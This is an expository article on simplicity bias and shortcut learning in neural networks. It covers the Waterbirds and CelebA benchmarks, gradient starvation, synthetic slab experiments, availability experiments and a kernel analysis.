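# Simplicity bias and shortcut features: why gradient-trained networks prefer easy cues

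## Features, shortcuts and what training optimizes

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of the input, even when a more complicated function would fit the training data just as well. Researchers first studied it to explain why very large networks work on new data. Since about 2020, they have also used it to explain why networks fail, because the simplest function that fits the training data sometimes depends on the wrong features.

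Suppose a network has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, nearly all the waterbirds have water behind them and nearly all the landbirds have trees. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, and these photographs have at least two. The bird itself, with its bill, feet and plumage, is a core feature because its relation to the label holds in training and in use. The background is a spurious feature because waterbirds can also appear in woods, and outside the training photographs the correlation between background and label can vanish or reverse. If the network relies on the background because it is easy to learn, the background is a shortcut.

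Usage in the literature is looser. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that most authors treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that, in training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in use. This definition is too narrow to cover the bird example, because the bird already settles the label and the background adds no information. The question is why networks use the background anyway, when they have no statistical need for it.

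Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right training label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how predictive it is. In a photo of a loon on a lake, the lake fills most of the picture, while telling the loon from a crow requires distinguishing finer details, so the background is plausibly more available even though it is less predictive.

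Testing a network on more images from the training distribution will not expose a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. At least three cues are enough to solve the original task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Finding out which one the network uses requires test images in which these cues no longer occur together. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used the position shortcut, so the architecture affects which shortcuts are available.

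### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on their usual background. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

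Their second image dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity portraits. The label is hair color, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset records it. The correlation comes from the original photographs rather than from image editing. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) notes that over 94% of the blond training images show women.

Crossing the label with the spurious attribute gives four groups in each dataset. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

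| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

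The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. In Waterbirds, the minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, a predictivity of 95%, but on exactly half of the test images.

CelebA fits the scheme less neatly. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right on only 55% of the training images, whereas always answering "not blond" is right on 85%. The largest group, non-blond women, breaks the rule. Gender predicts hair color well only for men, 2% of whom are blond, and blond men are the one scarce group.

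Average accuracy hides what happens in small groups, so researchers report worst-group error, the highest error among the four. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write it for a model $w$ and groups $g$ as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \Pr(w \text{ misclassifies } x \mid x \text{ in group } g).$$

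In the 2019 experiments, a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on other photographs reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA after ordinary training. In the worst group, its test accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. On the training images, it was at least 99.9% accurate in every group.

A network that used only the background would score zero on both Waterbirds minority groups, so a network at 60% is also using the bird. Part of its error may come from class imbalance rather than backgrounds, since waterbirds make up under a quarter of the training set. The worst group in CelebA can have just 180 test images, so an accuracy of 41% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues also warn that their balanced Waterbirds validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Both datasets remain standard.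 *SAGE* (2026) uses both, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses Waterbirds.

### Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss

Code the label as $y = +1$ for a waterbird and $y = -1$ for a landbird. The network computes a logit $f(x)$, its raw score for "waterbird", and the function $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ turns that score into a probability. The product $m = y f(x)$ is the example's margin. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows as the example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. (In a linear model, dividing $m$ by the length of the weight vector gives the actual distance to the boundary, and many authors keep the word "margin" for that distance.) The cross-entropy loss of one example is

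$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

and the direction in which it pushes the weights $w$ is

$$-\nabla_w \ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\, \nabla_w f(x).$$

The fraction is the example's remaining error, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Gradient descent adds up these terms over the examples and moves the weights a small step along the sum. So each example contributes to the step in proportion to its remaining error, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5.

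The Waterbirds counts illustrate gradient starvation, in which learning one feature weakens the training signal for another. Suppose a model has one weight, on a background feature that equals +1 for water and −1 for land. Its loss is lowest when the weight is about 2.94. At that point, the remaining error is 0.05 on each of the 4,555 majority images and 0.95 on each of the 240 minority images. Each group's errors sum to about 228, and the two groups push the weight in opposite directions. If the model then gets a second weight, on a perfect detector of the bird, all 4,795 images push that weight in the same direction, but their combined push is only about 456, compared with about 2,400 before the model learned the background.

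Half of the remaining pull comes from the 240 exceptions. A model can remove their error by learning to recognize the bird. An overparameterized model, meaning one large enough to fit every training example, can also memorize the exceptions one by one, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two solutions. Sagawa and colleagues use "memorizing" to mean classifying the minority training images correctly through patterns that fail on new images from the same groups.

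Training also doesn't naturally stop at perfect accuracy, because the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent makes the direction of its weights converge to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

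Networks are not linear in their weights, so much of the theory uses the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output stays close to $f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0)$, where $w_0$ are the initial weights. This is a linear model on fixed features, and its training can be solved exactly. Because its features are fixed, the model does not capture how networks of ordinary width learn new ones.

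### Senses of "simple"

The literature defines "simple" in several ways. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. One piece is enough if one class has high values of the feature and the other has low values, while classes that alternate in five bands require four.

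Another measure of simplicity is frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and networks often fit the low-frequency part of a target first, according to results cited in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026). A third measure is the number of input directions that affect the output. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites 2023 work by Morwani and colleagues in which two-layer networks tended to depend on only a low-dimensional projection of the input.

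The last sense is length of description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending the training labels to someone who already has the images. One first sends a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then whatever the model leaves uncertain about the $N$ labels:

$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The number of bits needed to describe a rule is fixed, while the number needed to encode the labels given that rule grows with the data. A short, crude rule therefore gives the smaller total on small datasets, and a longer, more accurate one does so on large datasets. In Waterbirds, each label still takes about 0.29 bits to encode for someone who knows only the background, and none for someone who can recognize the bird. Over 4,795 images, recognizing the bird saves roughly 1,370 bits, or less than 200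 bytes. The bird rule gives the smaller total only if its description exceeds that of the background rule by less than this saving. That seems very unlikely for a rule about bills and feet described from scratch, but a learning algorithm can come with prior knowledge, as Marty and colleagues note, and a network that has already seen many animals may be able to describe a bird in few bits.

These measures can disagree. Whether an image has an odd number of black pixels takes one line to state, but changing any pixel flips the answer, so the function is simple by description and about as complex as possible by frequency. The five-band and one-piece features each vary along a single direction, so they are equally simple by direction, but they differ fourfold by pieces. A finding that networks favor simple functions by one measure is therefore not, without further argument, evidence that they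 do so by another. The field has not settled on a measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose another in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along the line between two data points and take its average degree, weighted by the size of the coefficients.

### Simplicity as an explanation of generalization

Classical learning theory explained success on new data by limits on the complexity of the functions a model could represent. This explanation does not work for large networks, which have enough capacity to fit randomly assigned labels perfectly but still classify new images well when trained on true labels. Many solutions fit the training data, so something in the training process must favor those that generalize. A bias toward simple functions was an attractive candidate because real regularities are often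 simpler than noise.

Several results supported the idea of a simplicity bias. Linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier, and deep networks tend to fit coarse structure before they memorize noise. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs in 27 configurations and found that a lower polynomial degree correlated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and that this correlation was stronger than for the other measures they tried. Part of the bias seems to exist before training, because random weights tend to produce simple functions, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) recounts. It is uncertain how much of this bias survives training. When Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the initial weights, test accuracy differed by 26.5 points under slow stochastic gradient descent and not at all under a well-tuned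 standard recipe. They did not measure simplicity itself, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring a trained network's preferences from an untrained one.

Shah and colleagues raised two objections to the favorable view of simplicity bias. First, maximum-margin classifiers are robust to small changes in the input and real networks are not, so the linear theory must be incomplete. Second, earlier work had studied data in which every predictive feature was simple, where the bias could do no harm. The bias can do harm when simple and complex features compete, and Shah and colleagues reported an extreme form in which networks ignore every predictive feature except the simplest. Still, the bias is not bad in general. According to Marty and colleagues, it delays a model's shift from relying on the background to relying on the bird, but it also keeps the model from memorizing, for example,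 a large bank of watermarks that happen to reveal the label. Whether the bias helps depends on whether the core feature is simpler or more complex than the cues that compete with it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on constructed data can establish which feature a network uses, because the experimenter knows both features and can scramble one at a time. They do not show whether real photographs or text resemble the constructed data. Measurements of a trained network's internal activations can show whether information about the neglected feature is still present, but its presence does not prove that the output depends on that information.

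A mathematical analysis can explain the mechanism step by step and state the conditions it requires. These are usually a linear model, two layers or extreme width, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the cleanest guarantees do not extend directly to deep networks. Comparisons of architectures and optimizers use networks closer to those used in practice, but two training recipes rarely differ in only one respect. In experiments by Das and colleagues, Adam (an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight) at first seemed far less sensitive to initialization than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most of the difference disappeared after they raised SGD's learning rate and added a penalty on large weights.

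Training methods that reduce reliance on a shortcut are of the most practical interest and the hardest to interpret, because a method can work for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% at the usual settings, but rose to 86.7% when they added a strong penalty on large weights. The same penalty without the new objective gave 37.8%, so neither change alone accounts for the gain.

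## Experiments with one simple feature and many complex ones

Shah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that networks can ignore every predictive feature except the simplest. Their evidence comes from data they built out of one-dimensional blocks. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate in k bands separated by gaps. The linear block is the simplest because its decision boundary needs only one linear piece, while a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six. In a noisy linear block, a fraction p of the examples fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their label. A classifier that uses only this block must guess on those examples, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − p/2. The block still counts as simple because a single threshold reaches that accuracy.

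Each example in the synthetic datasets usually has 50 coordinates, one per block. In the dataset LMS-5, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In MS-(5,7), one is a 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slabs, so even the simplest feature needs a nonlinear boundary. Any single coordinate determines the label. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simplest coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs are not too hard to learn.

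The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Nobody counted linear pieces for these images, so the claim that the digit is simpler rests on judgment. The digit may also be easier to extract for reasons other than simplicity, and other experiments vary ease of extraction separately.

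### Shuffling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues test whether a trained network uses a feature by replacing the feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but removes its relation to the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depended on the feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network wasn't using it. They also report AUC, which measures how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

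| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest shuffled | AUC, all others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear coordinate | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data and four standard image networks on MNIST-CIFAR. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, gave the same result. Its AUC stayed at 1.0 when Shah and colleagues shuffled all 249 complex features and fell to 0.5 when they shuffled only the simple one.

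Shuffling the complex features barely changed the logits either. This is stronger evidence than the AUC, because a network that gave the slabs a little weight could still rank every example correctly even if shuffling them changed its logits.

The result held for four activation functions, three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp), several strengths of regularization, and initial weights scaled by factors from 0.1 to 10. It did not always hold when the initial weights came partly or wholly from a trained network. Shah and colleagues mixed random weights with those of a network that already solved the task using 7-slabs, then trained the mixture on data that also had a linear coordinate. When at most half of the mixture came from the trained network, the final network used only the linear coordinate. When they started from the trained network alone, the final network used both the slabs and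 the linear coordinate. Many image networks, including the one in the Waterbirds experiments, start from pretrained weights, so results from random initialization may understate how much such networks use complex features.

### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

In the datasets above, a network loses no accuracy by ignoring the complex features as long as the test data resemble the training data. Shah and colleagues therefore made a version with one noisy linear coordinate and 49 clean 7-slabs. With p = 0.1, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy using only the linear coordinate and 100% using any one slab. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes and, for each size, kept the best of 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%. So the bias can reduce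 accuracy even on data from the training distribution.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than a classifier can reach using the linear coordinate alone. The networks must have memorized most of the examples that such a classifier would get wrong, although using a slab would have classified them correctly and generalized to new data.

Once a network uses the linear coordinate, most of the remaining error comes from the roughly 4,000 ambiguous examples out of 40,000, so this is not quite a free choice between a feature with 95% accuracy and one with 100%. The check that the slabs are learnable used all 40,000 examples. If 4,000 are too few to learn a 7-slab in 50 dimensions, the networks had little alternative to memorizing by the time the slabs would have helped.

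The result also bears on the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which enough data favors a longer, more accurate rule. The noisy linear rule leaves about one bit to encode for each ambiguous example, or 4,000 bits in total. A 7-slab rule needs five more thresholds than the linear rule, and these take far fewer than 4,000 bits to write down. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to the slab rule, but these networks did not. The theory can explain this if a slab takes many bits to describe in a network's terms. In Marty and colleagues' own experiments on colored digits, networks did change features roughly as their description-length estimates predicted. When the simple feature is always right, as in LMS-5, the theory predicts no switch however large the dataset, because the simple rule leaves nothing more to encode.

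### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in a small case. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the $d$ input coordinates are

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = \frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad x_3,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random sign. The first coordinate is linear. The second is a 3-slab, equal to 0 for negative examples and to +1 or −1 for positive ones. The rest is noise. The network has $k$ hidden units,

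$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad v_j = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt k},$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training changes only the weights $w$, by mini-batch gradient descent on the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, starting from small random values. The number of examples has to be at least of order $d^2$. The theorem states that, with probability close to 1, the trained network has a test error of at most $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$, and every hidden unit satisfies

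$$|w_{1j}| = \frac{2}{\sqrt k}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big), \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The weight on the linear coordinate is thus larger than the weight on the slab by a factor of at least order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, and the slab weight stays close to its initial size.

This happens because of how the examples' gradients add up. The product $y x_1$ is +1 for every example, so all examples push a unit's linear weight in the same direction, and with a step size of $\eta$ that weight changes by about $\eta v_j/2$ per step. The product $y x_2$ is +1 for half of the positive examples, −1 for the other half and 0 for the negative examples, so the pushes on the slab weight almost cancel. The remaining gradient comes from the ReLU and is roughly proportional to the slab weight itself,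 which starts out tiny. The slab weight has therefore hardly grown when the margins approach 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero, after about $4/\eta$ steps.

Shah and colleagues add that the conclusion holds even if the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab does. However, the theorem describes a limit rather than their 50-dimensional experiments. As written, the proof's conditions require $d$ to exceed $e^{800}$ even at the largest usable step size. The theorem also uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once the margin reaches 1, while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. It therefore doesn't settle whether a network trained longer on cross-entropy would eventually use the slab.

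### Adversarial changes and misplaced confidence

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make a classifier wrong. On LMS-5, an attacker trying to fool a classifier that averaged the predictions from all $d$ coordinates would have to alter a large share of them, which takes a change of length about $\sqrt d$. A change of constant length is enough to fool a network that uses only the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which add the same change to every input, and found that nearly all of the change fell on the simplest feature (99.6% on LMS-5 and 99.3% on MNIST-CIFAR). Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation, which would explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another.

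Because the logits are unchanged, when the photograph shows a truck and the digit is a zero, the network is as confident in "car" as it would be if both agreed. Methods that use low confidence to detect unusual inputs would miss such cases.

Shah and colleagues connect these findings to shortcuts by hypothesizing that spurious features in practice tend to be the simple ones. Their experiments do not test this, because none of the features they use is spurious until they shuffle it.

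### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so it helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues first trained ensembles on 5-slabs only. Networks with different random starting weights learned to use different slabs. A single network reached 75% accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten did about 15 and 20 points better. They then used 7-slabs and a linear coordinate with p = 0.5, which supports only 75% accuracy. Every network used the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. Both training sets were kept small so that single networks would overfit. These results do not cover ensembles whose members are forced to differ, which some later training methods build.

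Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, rewards larger margins, but it did not lead networks to use the complex features when Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. A classifier using only the 5-slabs can withstand perturbations of length up to 0.30, and one using all twenty features can withstand 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer became fully robust up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, without using the 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy was 50%. The paper attributes this to optimization problems, so the experiment does not include a network that trained successfully in the range where the complex features were necessary.

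On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from near zero to at least 98%, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still did not use the photographs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack could change each pixel by 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers commonly treat as imperceptible on CIFAR images. Changes that large can probably ruin the photograph, in which case it is reasonable for a network not to use it. The table of these results also lists accuracies near 50% under a heading that refers to shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The heading is probably a mistake, because elsewhere in the paper shuffling the photographs left the AUC of ordinarily trained networks at 1.00.

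### Shortcuts that people cannot see

A feature can be simple for a network even when people can't see it, unlike a digit placed above a photograph. The evidence comes from availability attacks, which add tiny perturbations to training images so that a network trained on them fails on clean ones. "Availability" here refers to whether data can be used for training, not how easily a model extracts a feature. Proponents of these attacks want to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission.

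Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked why several such attacks work although they use quite different methods. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, and it reached between 91.5% and 100% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% on the clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were therefore much simpler to classify than the images.

Yu and colleagues then generated perturbations from scratch. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a hypercube, enlarged each value into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down to a typical change of 6/255 of the pixel range. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these perturbations added scored 13.5% on clean test images, where chance is 10%, compared with 94.7% when trained on clean images.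 On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 10.8%.

Linear separability does not fully explain these attacks. Without the enlargement into blocks, Yu and colleagues' perturbations failed against training with random crops and flips, and test accuracy remained high. Perturbations that are not linearly separable can also work. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examines an attack whose perturbations are autoregressive, meaning that each value depends on neighboring ones. A linear classifier reached only 39.6% accuracy on these perturbations, compared with 53.9% on clean images in the same setup, yet networks trained on the perturbed images performed at chance on clean ones. Convolutional filters respond well to patterns among neighboring pixels, so a feature that is complex for a linear model may be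 simple for a convolutional network, which a count of linear pieces would miss.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that networks trained on perturbed images often learn something about the objects. They froze the networks' internal features and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. The highest accuracy was 43.3% with Yu and colleagues' perturbations and 70.0% with one of the other attacks, compared with 36.0% for a network with random features.

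### Where complex features keep their influence

In the main experiments by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature determines the label for at least nine in ten training examples. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) instead combines each photograph with a digit that only narrows the choice to two of four labels. The label is car, cat, dog or truck, depending on the photograph. In training, the digit is 1 for cars and cats and 2 for dogs and trucks. In testing, every kind of photograph appears with both digits.

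A ResNet-18 labeled 99.7% of the test images with a 1 as "car" or "cat", whatever the photograph showed. When the photograph showed a dog, it chose "cat" 99% of the time. The network used the digit to narrow the labels to two and the photograph to choose between them. Overall accuracy was 49.2%, about the most this procedure allows, since half of the test images carry the wrong digit. But the network correctly distinguished animals from vehicles in 96.8% of cases, nearly as often as a network trained on photographs alone (98.3%).

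When Du made the labels follow the digits instead, accuracy was 99.2% and the photographs had almost no effect, as in the original MNIST-CIFAR experiment. In a three-level version, the network used the position of a white patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the error that remains after a network learns the simple feature. A network that uses only the digit must split its probability between two labels, so the error on each of Du's 20,000 training images stays at 0.5 until the network uses the photograph or memorizes the image. In LMS-5, the linear coordinate can remove the error on every example. The noisy dataset falls between these two cases because 4,000 of its 40,000 examples are ambiguous.

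A network can learn a complex feature even when only a tenth of the training examples lack the simple one, if the complex feature is learnable from that tenth. When Yu and colleagues perturbed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and left the rest clean, a ResNet-18 scored 85.7% on clean test images, compared with 82.6% after training on the clean tenth alone. The test images had no perturbation, so the network must have learned to recognize objects. The result does not show which cue the network would follow if a perturbation pointed to the wrong class.

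A network can use a complex feature within a subgroup without having learned it fully. When Du retrained the last layer of the ResNet-18 on data without the misleading pairing, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on photographs alone. Du suggests that the intermediate layers had lost some of the information, and cautions that such strict hierarchies may be hard to observe outside synthetic data. The hierarchies were already less clear when Du used blur, fog and other image corruptions as the simple cue.

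In more ordinary settings, the preference for simple features seems to be a matter of degree. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) estimated how much each of many features inside a trained vision model contributed to the logits. By the end of training, the more important features tended to be simpler, but this is a much weaker preference than relying on one feature exclusively. Simplicity may not be the only factor. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) argues that a network may be unable to learn a feature that lies in an unfavorable direction of the input space. Shah and colleagues rotated their synthetic data at random, so they did not vary direction systematically.

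Recent work also indicates that how much networks neglect the photographs depends on how they are trained. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the digit-and-photograph task in successive rounds, using projected gradient descent, which keeps the weights within a permitted set. Classifiers fitted to the middle layers recovered the content of the photographs much better from late-round networks than from early-round ones. This shows that the later networks carried more information about the photographs, but not that their predictions depended on it.

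## Experiments that vary how available and how predictive a feature is

Hermann and colleagues built datasets that separate a feature's simplicity from other properties that make it easy to extract, such as how much of the input it fills. In most of their experiments, a classifier needs only one threshold to use either feature, so the two features are equally simple when measured by the number of linear pieces. They differ only in how often each predicts the correct label and how strongly each appears in the input.

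### Generating the data

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and two hidden values. One, $z_s$, is the potential shortcut, and the other, $z_c$, is the core feature. ("Core" here means only the more predictive and less available of the two.) Within each class the values follow a normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\, y \;\sim\; \mathcal N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

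The best threshold for either value alone is zero, so that value's predictivity is $\Phi(\mu)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\mu$. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. In the main experiments, the core feature always has a predictivity of 0.9, and $\sigma$ is 0.6.

The network does not see these two values. It sees a vector of 100 numbers,

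$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification, and it stands for things like a pattern that recurs all over an image or varies over a wide range. Availability also has a second control, called nesting. Before adding a feature to the input, Hermann and colleagues can pass it through a random network of several tanh layers (tanh is a smooth function that squashes large values), and a model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

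Amplifying the shortcut adds no information about the label, so it gives no statistical reason to prefer that feature. A linear classifier can cancel the amplification by shrinking the corresponding weight, so the best achievable accuracy is the same whether the shortcut is 64 times stronger than the core feature or equally strong.

### Measuring shortcut bias

Using the shortcut a little improves accuracy in these data, because both features are sometimes wrong. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the core feature alone gives the right label 90.0% of the time. The best combination of the two raises this to 90.7%, with about two and a half times as much weight on the core feature as on the shortcut. This optimal classifier is therefore a better baseline for the network than one that ignores the shortcut.

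For the comparison, Hermann and colleagues feed the trained network 900 probes, which cover a 30-by-30 grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and compute its reliance on the shortcut:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of probes, and $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the network puts probe $i$ in the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the reliance of the optimal classifier. The optimal classifier comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting the best linear boundary between two normal distributions.

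A network with a positive bias can still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.5 would still rely more on the core feature, but it would use the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does.

### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples for 100 passes, using SGD on squared error, and averaged ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they were biased toward the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The result held for other values of $\sigma$ (0.4 and 0.8). Because the loss was squared error, the bias does not depend on cross-entropy loss.

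The next experiment fixed the amplification ratio at 64 and the predictivities at 0.85 and 0.9, and varied the size of the network. Bias grew with depth. In a separate test of two-layer networks, with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, while linear models were relatively unbiased.

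The short training run, only 5,000 steps, may contribute to the bias. In a linear model with one weight per input, gradient descent fits a feature at a speed roughly proportional to the square of its amplification. If the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, gradient descent fits it about 4,000 times faster. Longer training might remove some of the bias, but unfinished training does not explain why nonlinear networks were more biased than linear ones trained on the same schedule.

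### The kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also argue mathematically that nonlinearity causes the bias, using the neural tangent kernel for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how much learning from the input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Averaging one of the kernel's eigenfunctions over the data, with the kernel as weights, only multiplies that function by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The trained network's output is a combination of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues.

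To find these eigenfunctions, they assume that the noise is very small, so that each class sits in a tight cluster. The clusters lie at $+A\mu$ and $-A\mu$, where $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ holds the two class means and $A$ multiplies them by the amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$. For a linear network, the only eigenfunction is proportional to the inner product $\langle A\mu, x\rangle$. The kernel of a ReLU network involves a function of the angle between two inputs. This function is hard to integrate, so they approximate it by the quadratic $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle. The approximate kernel has two eigenfunctions: the linear function above and one that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

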